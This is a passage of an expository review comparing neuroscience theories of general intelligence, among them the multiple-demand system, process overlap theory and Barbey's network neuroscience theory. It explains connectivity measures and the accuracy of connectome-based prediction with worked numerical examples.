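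The most precise map comes from Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*. They used scans of 449 participants in the Human Connectome Project and a map that divides the cortex into 180 regions per hemisphere. *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* summarises their finding that the response shared across three kinds of mental demand was strongest in ten regions per hemisphere, which they called the core. The shared response was weaker in another seventeen regions per hemisphere.

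The core is therefore about 6% of the regions on the map, compared with the fifth of the cortical map that Thiele and colleagues matched to P-FIT. Although the core regions lie far apart, their activity was strongly correlated when people rested. The whole multiple-demand core is part of the frontoparietal network, while the 17 weaker regions are split between this network and others.

The system also responds when people use skills too recent for evolution to have shaped it for them, such as reading computer code. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* reports strong responses in both hemispheres when people worked through programs in Python, a text-based language, and in ScratchJr, which uses pictures. In the comparison task, people solved problems with the same content written in ordinary sentences, so the content alone does not explain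 the response.

These results leave open what the regions are responding to. Hard tasks usually take longer and require more effort, eye movements and error correction, any of which might raise activity. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* controlled for eye movements. Participants moved their eyes through a maze in several steps, and in a control task they made similar eye movements without having to decide how to reach a goal. The maze still produced the multiple-demand pattern in humans, along with activity in nearby regions that help direct attention. The activity in these nearby regions suggests that the system's borders depend partly on which tasks researchers use to find them.

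The study also scanned two macaque monkeys doing the maze task. Some of their active regions corresponded to those in humans, but the monkeys had one active patch in lateral frontal cortex where humans had several. Two monkeys are too few to connect the extra patches with human intelligence, and only one of the monkeys shared the parietal activity seen in humans.

Hussain and colleagues prefer P-FIT partly because they think rival theories have less varied evidence or focus on activity in particular tasks. The first criticism is partly fair, since the case for the multiple-demand system relies heavily on functional imaging. The second mostly doesn't apply, because the theory is based on the brain response that very different tasks have in common. A better criticism is that nearly everyone shows this response, so it doesn't explain why some people solve more hard problems than others.

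### Losing hold of the goal

Duncan's best evidence about differences between people came from a task that requires almost no reasoning. In the procedure Kovacs and Conway describe, participants watched two streams of letters and digits on a screen. They read the letters aloud from one stream and ignored the other. Near the end of each trial, a plus sign meant they should watch the right-hand stream, and a minus sign meant they should watch the left. Some people repeatedly ignored the sign, although they could state the rule correctly before and after the test. Duncan called this goal neglect.

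Goal neglect was almost universal among people whose fluid intelligence was more than one standard deviation below average (an IQ below 85) and very rare among those above average. When the researchers pointed out errors after each trial, people who had neglected the rule performed normally. They were able to do the task, but the rule had not been controlling their behavior.

In later experiments, neglect increased when people were given more complicated instructions, even when the extra instructions did not change what they had to do at the time. Adding letters or digits to monitor had no effect. These results fit the idea that people with low fluid intelligence have trouble assembling all the rules of a task into something they can use.

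Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, tested the same idea in the scanner. Participants looked for targets according to several independent rules but applied only one rule at a time. Adding rules to the task made people of lower fluid intelligence perform worse, even though the rule they were applying was no harder. These people also had weaker responses across the multiple-demand system to events where a rule mattered. This is close to what Duncan's mechanism predicts, but missing an event might have caused the weaker response, rather than the reverse.

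*Neural mechanisms of general fluid intelligence* describes a similar result. Forty-eight people took Raven's matrices and then did a memory task in which they compared each item with the one three places earlier. The preceding items made some trials especially confusing. On these trials, people with higher fluid intelligence were more accurate and had more activity in several regions. The analysis suggested that activity in frontal and parietal regions might account for the link between intelligence and accuracy.

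The studies Sternberg pointed to found the opposite, and Kovacs and Conway also cite work in which people of lower ability had more frontal activity. Both results could be right. Someone of low ability may have to work harder than others on a moderately difficult problem, but lose track of a very difficult one. If so, researchers can't use the theory to predict whether high scorers will have more or less activity unless they know how hard the task is for each person. Few studies have measured the effects of ability and difficulty together. One that did, by Kievit and colleagues, found three areas where activity varied with both, including the precuneus, which lies outside the multiple-demand core.

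### Hubs and the flow of activity

A small set of regions can organise thought only if it can influence the rest of the brain. Michael Cole, an American cognitive neuroscientist, has studied the connections through which it might do so. He and his colleagues found that the frontoparietal network is one of the most widely connected in the brain. In a later study, Cole and Tal Yarkoni found that the overall connectivity of prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, predicted both intelligence and the ability to keep behaviour on course. Kovacs and Conway, who cite both results, also report that functional connectivity differs more between people in the frontoparietal network than in any other, which makes it a good place to look for the sources of differences in intelligence.

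Cole and his colleagues also have a more general account of how connections give a region its function. They estimate the activity of one region from the activity of the others by a simple calculation:

predicted activity = Σ (activity of another region × strength of its connection to this one)

Suppose three regions have activity levels of 2, 1 and 0.5, and their connections to a fourth have strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. The predicted activity of the fourth is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1. If the second and third connections swapped strengths, the prediction would fall to 0.7, even though the activity of the three regions stayed the same. Repeating the calculation for every region gives a predicted pattern for the whole brain, which researchers can compare with a real recording.

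Models of this kind have predicted how patterns that carry information about a task form in real brain data. Cole takes this as evidence that a region's function emerges mainly from the activity it receives through its connections. But some success is to be expected, because functional connectivity often helps predict one region's activity from another's even if no activity passes between them. The test is stronger when the connections are estimated from one recording, such as a resting scan, and the activity comes from another.

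Cole sets out the full theory in *Brain Flows*, which Princeton University Press will publish in November 2026, according to his newsletter, Neural Flows. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, he claims that flows of activity are the fundamental units of brain function and cognition. The bookseller Backstory's description of the book presents compositionality, the ability to reuse the same representations in new combinations, as central. This is close to Duncan's idea that people build new mental programs out of parts. But in Duncan's account a particular system assembles these programs, while Cole applies the same principle to every region and holds that frontal hubs are important because of their position in the network.

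### Thomson's general factor without a general cause

The accounts so far assume that something in the brain corresponds to fluid intelligence, if not to g. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that this assumption isn't needed to explain why test scores correlate. He imagined the mind as a large pool of independent elements, later called bonds, with each test drawing on a random sample.

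Suppose there are 1,000 processes, and being good at one says nothing about being good at another. Each process varies between people with a variance of 1, and a person's score on a test is the sum of their levels on the processes it uses. Two tests each draw at random on half of the pool, or 500 processes. A process in the first test has a one in two chance of also being in the second, so the tests should share about 250. Only these shared processes make the scores vary together, which gives a covariance of 250. Each test has a variance of 500. The expected correlation is therefore

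250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5.

The size of the pool doesn't affect this average, but correlations between pairs of tests vary less around it when the pool is larger. With only eight processes and four in each test, two tests could share anywhere from none to all four, so their correlation could range from 0 to 1. With 1,000 processes, about 95% of pairs would have a correlation between 0.47 and 0.53.

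If ten tests all correlate at 0.5, the first principal component has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 out of 10. It therefore accounts for 55% of the total variance, more than in most real batteries. Yet any one process has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in all ten tests, so there is a large general factor even though only about one of the thousand processes would be common to them all.

More generally, if one test draws on a fraction p of the pool and another on a fraction q, their expected correlation is √(pq). Tests that each use a third of the processes would correlate at 0.33. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical proof that no statistical analysis of test scores can distinguish this kind of model from one with a single common cause, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

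That evidence counts against Thomson's version. The formula implies that the more processes a test uses, the more strongly it should correlate with other tests, but some tests that seem to measure very little correlate strongly with g. Brain damage can also impair one ability and spare others, which is hard to explain if every test draws at random on processes throughout the brain. In Duncan's 2000 study, tasks that correlated strongly with g did not activate more of the brain in general.

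### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's central idea but drop the random sampling. In their process overlap theory, a test draws on processes specific to its content, such as verbal or spatial ones, and on executive processes, which control attention, keep goals in mind and suppress unsuitable responses. Executive processes are used in many more kinds of test than specific ones are. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* stresses that no single process is necessary for every item on every test.

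The number puzzle shows why a test's content can be misleading. Psychologists usually classify the puzzle as numerical and matrix problems as figural, but scores on the two correlate strongly. Kovacs and Conway explain this by proposing that both require people to suppress an obvious rule and find another. In their view, rejecting 16 uses some of the same processes as giving up a first guess about a pattern of shapes.

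The theory also differs from Thomson's in how processes combine. Thomson added them up, so a strength could make up for any weakness. Kovacs and Conway treat each domain, such as executive or spatial, as a separate hurdle. In simplified form, their equation is

chance of a correct answer = F(s₁) × F(s₂) × …, where F(s) = eˢ / (1 + eˢ).

Each domain has its own s, which measures how far the person's processes in that domain exceed what the item demands. If s is 0, the person has a 50% chance of clearing that domain's hurdle. On an item with an executive and a spatial hurdle, someone with s = 2 on both has a 0.88 × 0.88, or about 78%, chance of clearing both. Someone with s = 2 on the spatial hurdle and −2 on the executive one has a 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%, chance. If a strength in one domain could make up for a weakness in the other, the two values would cancel out and the second person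 would have a 50% chance.

Poor executive processes therefore hide differences in other abilities. For a person with an executive s of 2, raising the spatial s from 0 to 2 increases the chance of success from 44% to 78%. With an executive s of −2, the same improvement increases it only from 6% to 10%. Among people with weak executive processes, most errors on all kinds of test come from executive failures, so scores on different tests should correlate more strongly. This matches a finding that goes back to Spearman: g accounts for more of the variance among people of lower ability than among people of higher ability. The theory also explains why a person's slowest responses in a reaction-time test predict g better than their fastest ones, since slow responses often reflect lapses of attention.

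On this theory, g results from the correlations between tests rather than causing them. Kovacs and Conway compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarises income, education and occupation without producing them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities and doesn't reflect an underlying general one. Executive processes depend mainly on prefrontal and partly on parietal cortex, the same regions as the multiple-demand system. Kovacs and Conway cite evidence that some frontal areas can handle only one thing at a time, and such areas could be the physical basis of the bottleneck.

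The theory's weak point is that researchers have not agreed on a list of executive processes. One influential study identified three: switching between tasks, updating what is in memory, and inhibition. Other studies have failed to find the same three. Without an agreed list, supporters can too easily explain a correlation between two tests by saying that both must use the same executive process.

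### Where the predictions differ

Frontal regions matter in each of these accounts, so greater frontal activity during hard tasks doesn't favor one account over another. The accounts differ in what they predict for some other results.

Thomson's theory is the only one that ties a test's correlation with g to the number of processes the test uses. Kovacs and Conway infer that, if Thomson is right, the correlation should rise with the number of active brain areas, wherever they are. Their own theory predicts that the correlation depends on how much a test involves particular areas. It also predicts that verbal and spatial working memory correlate more strongly in people of below-average ability than in people of above-average ability, and that this difference between the groups is smaller for simple short-term memory. Neither Duncan's theory nor Cole's gives any particular reason to expect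 this pattern.

Duncan's account makes the most specific prediction about why people fail. Adding parts to a problem should hurt the performance of people with low fluid intelligence, even if they do the parts one at a time and each part stays as easy as before. Dividing the problem up for them should remove much of their disadvantage. The content of multiple-demand activity should also change with each part. P-FIT instead suggests that different regions should be most involved at different stages.

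If Cole is right, the activity of frontal regions should be less informative than their connections to other regions. Two people with equally active frontal hubs should differ in ability if the connections from those hubs differ, and a model that includes these connections should predict how activity in other regions changes with the task.

Duncan's position differs from process overlap theory mainly over whether control is a single process. If there is one core process of focus and integration, people who are bad at one kind of control should tend to be bad at the others, which need not be true if there are several independent processes. Kovacs and Conway cite low correlations between scores on different executive tasks as evidence for separate processes. But scores on single tasks are noisy, which lowers correlations, and when researchers combined several tasks to measure switching, updating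 and inhibition, the three correlated with one another. This raises Thomson's problem on a smaller scale, because the correlations could mean that the three share a core process or that even these measures draw on overlapping processes.

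## The theory that intelligence is a property of the whole brain network

Aron Barbey, an American cognitive neuroscientist, proposes in *Network Neuroscience Theory of Human Intelligence* (2017) that g depends on the organisation of the whole connectome and on how readily it can reorganise itself for a new task. P-FIT and the multiple-demand account both trace differences in intelligence to how well a particular part of the brain works, but Barbey thinks there is no such part. The idea that the brain works as a whole goes back at least to Karl Lashley's experiments on rats in the 1920s, but Barbey ties it to measures that researchers can calculate from a brain scan.

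### The case against a seat of intelligence

Barbey sorts the rival theories by how much of the brain each one identifies as the basis of intelligence. An early theory locates it in the lateral prefrontal cortex, P-FIT and the multiple-demand account each locate it in one network, and process overlap theory locates it in several partly overlapping networks. He thinks they all make the mistake of looking for particular processes in particular places. He argues that tests measure g through knowledge, skills and strategies, but that g itself reflects differences in how people process information of every kind. Its basis should therefore be something that affects all processing.

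The breadth of g is compatible with a whole-brain basis but doesn't require one. A single frontal bottleneck of the kind Kovacs and Conway describe could affect performance on nearly every test, just as a weak battery, though it sits in one place, affects a car's lights, radio and starter motor. Evidence for the whole-brain theory therefore has to come from measurements of brains.

Barbey presents Godfrey Thomson as a forerunner who saw g as the product of interactions among many elements. This overstates the similarity, because the processes in Thomson's model don't have to communicate with one another. The mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, is a closer precursor. In this model, abilities develop partly on their own and partly through the growth of other abilities. For example, a child with a large vocabulary follows more of a mathematics lesson and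 may learn new words from it. Over the years, these mutual effects can make all abilities correlate without a common cause.

Barbey infers from the model that mental processes must be able both to work independently and to influence one another. He thinks the brain meets the first requirement with modules, which are groups of densely interconnected neighbouring regions, and the second by changing how the modules work together.

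### Short paths and tight clusters

The brain's wiring uses space, material and energy. Short connections use less of all three and carry signals quickly, which favours modules. A module can also change or suffer damage without disrupting the others. But a brain with only local connections would need many steps to combine information from distant regions, so it also needs some long ones.

Global efficiency measures how well a network meets this second need. For a network of n nodes, it is

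E = [1 / n(n − 1)] × Σ 1 / d(i, j).

Here d(i, j) is the smallest number of edges on any route from node i to node j, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different nodes. If every node connected directly to every other, E would be 1.

In a ring of eight nodes, each connected only to its two neighbors, every node has two others one step away, two that are two steps away, two that are three steps away, and one that is four steps away. The sum of 1/d for each node is 2 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.25 = 3.92. Dividing by the seven other nodes gives 0.56, which is also the efficiency of the whole ring because every node is in the same position.

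If a shortcut is then added between two opposite nodes, each of those two nodes has three others one step away and four others two steps away, so its sum rises to 5. The sums for the four nodes next to them rise to 4.17, and the sums for the two nodes farthest from the shortcut stay at 3.92. The total is 2 × 5 + 4 × 4.17 + 2 × 3.92 = 34.5, and dividing by the 56 ordered pairs gives an efficiency of 0.62. If the shortcut had instead joined two nodes only two steps apart, efficiency would have reached just 0.60.

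Some researchers instead use the average path length, the average number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes. Ramsey Wilcox, a doctoral researcher in Barbey's laboratory, describes efficiency this way in the Our Narratives interview *Ramsey Wilcox*. In the example, the shortcut reduces the average path length from 2.29 edges to 1.96. The two measures usually agree, but global efficiency can still be calculated when two nodes have no route between them. Their distance is infinite, so the pair adds 0 to the sum.

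The ring has short paths but no clusters. A node's clustering coefficient is the proportion of possible connections among its neighbours that exist. Four neighbours have six possible connections among them, so if three exist, the node's coefficient is 0.5. In the ring of eight, no two neighbours of the same node are connected, so every node's coefficient is 0, with or without the shortcut.

Small-worldness combines clustering (C) with average path length (L). It compares both with their values in a random network that has the same number of nodes and edges:

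small-worldness = (C / C of the random network) ÷ (L / L of the random network).

In a ring of 100 nodes that each connect to the nearest two on both sides, clustering is 0.5 and the average path is about 12.9 edges. A random network of the same size would have clustering of about 0.04 and an average path of about 3.4. The ring therefore has about 12.5 times the clustering and 3.8 times the path length, which gives a small-worldness of 12.5 ÷ 3.8, or about 3.3. If rerouting a few edges at random shortens the ring's average path to 6 and lowers clustering only to 0.43, small-worldness rises to about 6.1.

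Under a common rule, any network with a value above 1 counts as a small world. Even the original ring qualifies, although its paths are nearly four times as long as those of the random network. High clustering can offset long paths in the ratio, so checking clustering and path length separately is worthwhile.

Barbey cites studies that used several kinds of MRI and found small-world organisation in human brains. In his theory, modules support the specific abilities that single tests require, modules nested within larger modules support broad abilities such as fluid and crystallised intelligence, and general intelligence depends on the system as a whole.

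Barbey's account of this top level is not entirely consistent. He derives g from small-world organisation in the text, but one of his diagrams pairs general ability with a random network, which has high global efficiency and little clustering. If global efficiency were all that mattered, people with more randomly wired brains should be more intelligent. His answer seems to be that brain networks operate close to a tipping point between regular and random organisation, shifting towards the regular side for specific abilities and towards the random side for broad or general ones. Because this is a claim about changes over time, a single map of someone's connections can't confirm it.

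### Weak ties

Barbey gives a special role to weak ties, which in the brain are sparse connections that link separate modules. The term comes from the study of social networks, where an acquaintance may be the only link between two groups of close friends without being especially close to anyone in either group.

Evan Anderson, who worked with Barbey on an earlier test of five theories in 297 students, told the University of Illinois that strong connections involve busy hubs that form as we learn about the world and get better at familiar problems. Anderson said weak connections involve fewer nerve fibres but make it easier to adapt to unfamiliar problems.

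The term combines two properties, low strength and a bridging position, and only the second makes a network more efficient. Researchers who take strength into account usually define the length of an edge as one divided by its strength. If the ordinary edges in the ring of eight have a strength of 1 and the shortcut has a strength of 0.5, the shortcut counts as two steps. It shortens only the route between its two ends, and global efficiency rises from 0.56 to 0.57, compared with 0.62 when the shortcut counts as one step.

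The argument for weak ties therefore has to be about energy use and flexibility. Petrova (2026), in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*, says that weak connections take less energy to maintain and that neural activity can easily strengthen or weaken their influence. A brain with limited energy to maintain its connections might therefore do better with many weak long connections than with a few strong ones. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how nerve fibres behave that researchers can't check directly with MRI.

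Weak ties are also the hardest connections to measure. Diffusion MRI can produce false streamlines, and a false connection looks much like a weak one. Rules for discarding doubtful connections, such as the one Buchanan and colleagues used, can therefore remove real weak ones. Among the connections that remained in their data, long ones between lobes in the same hemisphere were particularly relevant to g, which supports the idea that distance matters.

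### States that are easy or hard to reach

In this theory, a brain state is a pattern of activity across all regions. Some states are easy to reach because the network has a direct route to them from the current state, while others take many intermediate steps. Barbey uses this distinction to explain the two main broad abilities.

Barbey argues that crystallised intelligence depends on easily reached states. Years of learning have shaped the connections that support familiar knowledge, so when someone hears the word "triangle", the brain can easily reach the pattern that represents its meaning. Strongly connected hubs make this possible, above all those in the default mode network, which supports memory for facts and events. Some hubs mainly serve their own module, while others link different modules. The participation coefficient used by Thiele and colleagues captures this difference. According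 to Barbey, almost 70% of the shortest paths in the brain run through a "rich club" of strongly connected hubs.

In Barbey's theory, fluid intelligence depends on brain states that are hard to reach. A new matrix puzzle requires a combination of rules that the person may never have used together, so the brain has to work to assemble a new representation. Barbey attributes this work to weak connections within the frontoparietal and cingulo-opercular networks, whose regions are good at moving the brain into hard-to-reach states. He agrees with Duncan that control regions matter for fluid intelligence, but he explains their importance by their effect on the rest of the brain. General intelligence, in his theory, is the capacity to move flexibly between easy-to-reach and hard-to-reach states.

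The theory predicts that a new skill will at first require states that are hard to reach, and with practice will come to depend on easier ones. Wilcox gives the example of a computer game that takes intense effort at the start and later becomes second nature. Researchers could test the prediction by scanning the same people as they learn.

Barbey's explanation of how ageing affects intelligence is less convincing. Fluid scores fall more than crystallised ones in later life, but they have also risen more from one generation to the next. He attributes both patterns to the greater flexibility of the networks behind fluid intelligence, which ageing can harm and better education and nutrition can improve. Flexibility may explain why fluid scores change more, but whether they rise or fall depends entirely on the other causes, such as ageing, education and nutrition.

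### Measuring control

The idea of easy and hard states comes from network control theory, which uses engineering methods for steering complex systems to study the brain. In its basic model, a region's activity at each step is a weighted sum of the other regions' activity at the previous step, as in Cole's models, plus any outside input. Researchers scale the connection strengths so that activity dies away when the input stops.

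Any pattern of activity in this model is a mixture of modes. A mode is a pattern across all regions that keeps its shape while it fades, shrinking by the same factor at every step. The modal controllability of region i measures how well input to that region can push the brain into states that are hard to reach:

modal controllability of i = Σ (1 − λj²) vij², summed over all modes j.

The eigenvalue λj is the factor by which mode j shrinks at each step. It lies between −1 and 1, and if it is negative, the pattern also reverses sign at each step. When λj is close to 1 or −1, 1 − λj² is close to 0, and the mode fades so slowly that a little input keeps it going. When λj is close to 0, 1 − λj² is close to 1, and the mode vanishes almost at once and takes a lot of energy to maintain. The symbol vij measures how strongly region i takes part in mode j, and for each region the values of vij² add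 up to 1 across the modes. The formula is therefore an average of 1 − λj² weighted by vij², and it is high for a region that participates mainly in the modes that fade fastest.

Suppose that three regions form a row and that the middle one has a connection of strength 0.5 to each of the others. The three modes have λ values of about 0.71, −0.71 and 0, so 1 − λ² is 0.5, 0.5 and 1. For a region at either end, v² is 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which gives

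0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.75.

For the middle region, v² is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so its modal controllability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Average controllability is the corresponding measure for easy-to-reach states. Its formula divides each vij² by 1 − λj² instead of multiplying by it. The result is 2 for the middle region and 1.5 for the end regions. The middle region, which is the hub, is therefore better at reaching easy states, and the end regions, which have fewer connections, are better at reaching hard ones, as Barbey's theory requires.

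The result for modal controllability has a simpler explanation, though. In a network like this, whose connections have the same strength in both directions, a region's modal controllability equals 1 minus the sum of the squares of its connection strengths. An end region has one connection of 0.5, so its value is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The middle region has two, so its value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A region therefore has high modal controllability whenever its connections are weak, wherever they lead. The rest of the network affects the value only through the initial scaling. Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026), in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*, point out this equivalence and a similar but approximate one for average controllability. They suspect the two measures are too closely related to explain two separate abilities.

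They tested this suspicion with 945 adults from the Human Connectome Project. If Barbey's account is right, modal controllability should be the better predictor of fluid intelligence, and average controllability the better predictor of crystallised intelligence. The researchers measured fluid intelligence with a matrix test and crystallised intelligence with a picture vocabulary test. They calculated both kinds of controllability for 360 brain regions, from the white-matter connections and from six patterns of functional connectivity that recur while people rest. They then predicted the scores of people whose data they had not used to fit the model.

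The two measures predicted fluid intelligence almost equally well, and the same was true of crystallised intelligence. Neither measure did significantly better than node strength, the sum of a region's connections. All three measures predicted g better than either broad ability. This last result is less informative than it seems, because g was estimated from a whole battery of tests and each broad ability from a single test, which measures it with more error.

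The locations also fit the theory poorly. Barbey's account suggests that modal control should matter most in the frontoparietal network. In the resting patterns, higher modal controllability went with higher g mainly in regions for vision, hearing, language and movement. People with higher g generally had higher average controllability in the frontoparietal, cingulo-opercular and default mode networks. The white-matter results were closer to his account, since the regions where modal controllability went with higher g included parts of the frontal lobes and the anterior cingulate.

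Ng and colleagues are careful not to overstate what they have refuted. They did not test whether mental effort corresponds to energy in the model, the assumption that connects hard-to-reach states to hard problems. Barbey could still be right about fluid intelligence if these measures fail to capture what he means, but his theory would then need better measures, because modal controllability is among its main links to brain data.

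### What "whole-brain property" means

In Barbey and Wilcox's theory, coordination across the brain sets the range of mental operations that the brain can support, and regions and networks carry those operations out. The theory does not claim that every region contributes to every thought. Wilcox told the University of Notre Dame, where he and Barbey work, that this coordination "does not carry out cognition itself".

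In his interview with Our Narratives, Wilcox compares coordination to the plumbing of a house. The layout of the pipes determines where water can flow, but the pipes don't push the water. He compares executive control to turning a tap, which determines where water actually flows. On this view, two people could have equally good control regions and still differ in intelligence, because one person's connections allow more combinations of processes than the other's.

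The comparison is compatible with Duncan's theory. The multiple-demand system could be the tap, and the connectome could determine how much that system can do. The two theories would then differ only on whether the multiple-demand system or the connectome explains more of the differences in intelligence between people.

Wilcox's distinction between coordination and executive control is hard to maintain for the hubs, however. Notre Dame's account describes regulatory hubs that select the right networks for each task and direct the brain's continuing activity, which sounds like executive control. Wilcox says that hubs in the frontoparietal network communicate more with the default mode network when someone recalls a memory, and more with a network for visual attention when the person looks at something. He attributes this to a mixture of fixed anatomy, learning and moment-to-moment change.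 If hubs are part of the coordination that explains g, then executive control is part of the explanation too.

### The 2026 study

Barbey's group tested four of the theory's predictions in January 2026. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 831 healthy young adults in the Human Connectome Project. According to the University of Notre Dame, the researchers also examined an independent sample of 145 adults from the INSIGHT Study, funded by an American intelligence research agency. They calculated g from participants' scores on tests of vocabulary, memory, reasoning and processing speed.

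The researchers combined white-matter pathways from diffusion MRI with functional connectivity from resting scans. As Petrova describes the method, they used observed activity to estimate how much information each structural connection could carry. This helps with diffusion MRI's difficulty in following fibres where they cross. Because the resulting map combines structure and function, its weak connections are not simply thin bundles of fibres.

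The researchers tested the first prediction, that many networks contribute to g, using data with far more connections than participants. To guard against fitting chance patterns, they used methods that shrink or remove the influence of most connections, and they cross-validated their models by fitting them on some people and testing them on others.

Connections from across the whole brain predicted g, and the useful ones involved all twelve networks on the researchers' map. Models that used only one network were less accurate. The news site Infobae reports that the whole-brain model was twice as accurate as one restricted to the frontoparietal network, and that removing any single network made little difference. If accuracy means the correlation between predicted and actual scores, doubling it from 0.15 to 0.30, for example, would still leave 91% of the variation in g unexplained. A whole-brain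 model also has many more connections to choose from than a single-network model. The result is evidence against the idea that only frontoparietal connections carry information about g, but it doesn't show that each network makes its own contribution, since several could carry the same information.

The second prediction concerned weak ties. Among the connections that helped predict g, the longer ones tended to be weaker. This fits the theory, but longer connections tend to be weaker in any brain, so the pattern is strong evidence only if it is more pronounced among the predictive connections than among the rest. Infobae's claim that more intelligent people have a larger share of long-range connections is a separate one, because a long connection can help predict g by being either stronger or weaker in high scorers.

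The third prediction was that g depends on regions that can drive the brain into hard-to-reach states, an ability measured by modal controllability. In people with higher g, some regions did have higher modal controllability. Petrova says these regions are in areas for executive function and vision, and Infobae says they are in the default mode, frontoparietal and cingulo-opercular networks. In the standard formula, modal controllability rises as a region's connections get weaker, so this result is not fully independent of the one about weak ties. Both could arise because high scorers have weaker connections in certain places.

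Only the fourth prediction, about small-world organisation, tests a property of the whole network. Higher scorers had brains with more clustering and shorter average paths, as the theory predicts, unlike the ring of 100 nodes, which had high clustering but long paths. Other researchers have had less success with such measures. PsyPost's *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* describes one example.

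The four results therefore support different claims. The prediction about distributed processing is that many networks matter. The prediction about modal control is that some regions matter more than others, which is close to what Cole says about frontal hubs. Only the small-worldness result directly supports the idea that intelligence depends on a property that no single region or network has by itself.

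Several limits apply to all four. The data are correlational, so they can't show whether a well-organised connectome makes people more intelligent or whether years of demanding mental work change the connectome. Wilcox also expects the insulation of nerve fibres and the efficiency of the brain's metabolism to contribute to intelligence. The participants in the main sample were young adults, so the same patterns may not hold in children or older people. The researchers who proposed the theory also carried out the study. Wilcox said none of the findings surprised him, because earlier research had largely convinced the team that the predictions were right.

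The researchers also used linear models, which Petrova notes can miss more complicated relationships. This is a serious limitation for testing the theory, because Barbey proposes that the brain does best with a balance between local specialisation and global integration, so people with too much or too little clustering should do worse than people in the middle. A linear model can detect that more small-worldness goes with higher g, but it can't detect a peak beyond which more of it does harm.

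Finally, the scans came from people at rest, although the theory is mainly about how networks change when a person faces a new problem. A resting scan can show an arrangement that might make such changes easier, but not whether they occur. Constant change at rest is not a sign of intelligence either, since Ng and colleagues found in 2024 that people who stayed longer in several recurring patterns of connectivity had higher g. To test flexibility as Barbey defines it, researchers would have to scan the same people during familiar and unfamiliar tasks and check whether those with higher g more easily reach the patterns each task requires.

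## Whether predicting intelligence from the whole brain shows that it is everywhere

In a 2026 study, Barbey's group used a model to predict g from connections all over the brain, and took its success as evidence that g depends on the whole brain. The group had reasoned the same way after an earlier test of five theories, when Barbey said in a statement published by Medical Xpress (2022) that intelligence "appears to emerge from the global architecture of the brain". But a model can use any signal that correlates with high scores, even one unrelated to how people think.

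### From connections to a predicted score

In that earlier test, reported in *Investigating cognitive neuroscience theories of human intelligence* (2022), Anderson and Barbey used a popular method called connectome-based predictive modelling. Researchers start with brain scans and test scores from a group of people. On a map of 200 regions, each person has 19,900 connections. The researchers correlate the strength of each connection with g across the group and keep the connections that pass a threshold, such as a correlation so large that chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. They add up the strengths of these connections to get one number for each person, then fit a straight line relating this number to g. Suppose the group averages 50 on this total and 100 on an IQ test, and each extra unit goes with half an IQ point. A new person with a total of 60 then gets a predicted IQ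 of 105.

This method can overfit, meaning it can learn chance patterns in one group that don't hold for other people. Even if no connection were related to g, about 199 of the 19,900 would pass the 1% threshold by chance. Their total would still correlate with g in that group, because the researchers chose connections that correlated with g there.

Cross-validation guards against this. Anderson and Barbey built the model on 296 of their 297 participants, predicted the score of the one left out, and repeated this for every participant. They then correlated the 297 predictions with the actual scores. Connections selected by chance add noise to the prediction for the person left out, so they make it less accurate. The selection of connections has to be repeated each time without that person's data, or chance will still inflate the measured accuracy somewhat. They also shuffled the scores among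 the participants 1,000 times and reran the procedure to see how well it did when the scores had no real relationship to the connections.

Leaving out one person at a time isn't always enough. The Human Connectome Project includes many siblings, whose brains and scores both tend to be similar, so a model could predict a person's score well partly because it was trained on their siblings. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out whole families. *Differences in the functional brain architecture of sustained attention and working memory* goes further and leaves out whole study sites. In that study, predicted and actual scores on a set of cognitive tests still correlated at about 0.3 in children from the left-out sites.

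### Predicting a fifth of the differences

In *A distributed brain network predicts general intelligence from resting-state human neuroimaging data*, Dubois, Galdi and colleagues (2018) applied a stricter version of the method to 884 young adults from the Human Connectome Project. Each had spent about an hour at rest in the scanner over two days. The researchers estimated g from ten tests and measured 64,620 connections among 360 regions. They gave each connection that passed the threshold its own weight, with a penalty to keep the weights small, instead of adding the connections up. They fitted the model with one of 410 families left out at a time, then tested it on that family. Predicted and actual g correlated at 0.46, and the model accounted for about 20% of the variance in g.

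IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so someone who guesses 100 for everybody will typically be wrong by 15 points. A model that accounts for 20% of the variance leaves 80% unexplained, and the typical error falls to

15 × √0.8 = 13.4 points.

An hour of scanning therefore improves the guess by 1.6 points. If scores and predictions follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.46 also means the model would rank two randomly chosen people correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a strong result for brain imaging. Total brain volume accounts for only about 9% of the variance, and Dubois and colleagues removed the effect of brain size before making their predictions.

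Some studies report higher accuracy. *Transdiagnostic connectome signatures from resting-state fMRI predict individual-level intellectual capacity* describes a model that accounted for 31% of the variance in IQ among 1,721 people from several diagnostic groups, which would reduce the typical error to 12.5 points. A mixed group like this may have a wider range of scores than the Human Connectome Project's volunteers, who tend to score towards the higher end, and a wider range makes prediction easier.

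Accuracy also depends heavily on measurement. Dubois and colleagues' model accounted for 17% of the variance in g with only the first day's scans, and 7% with only the second day's. It accounted for about 5% when they used all the scans but replaced g with the score on a single matrix test. An earlier group reported a correlation of 0.50 for this matrix test in 118 people, but revised it to 0.22 when more data were available. With similar methods and stricter controls, Dubois and colleagues got 0.09, which they raised to 0.26 only by aligning the brains better and improving the model.

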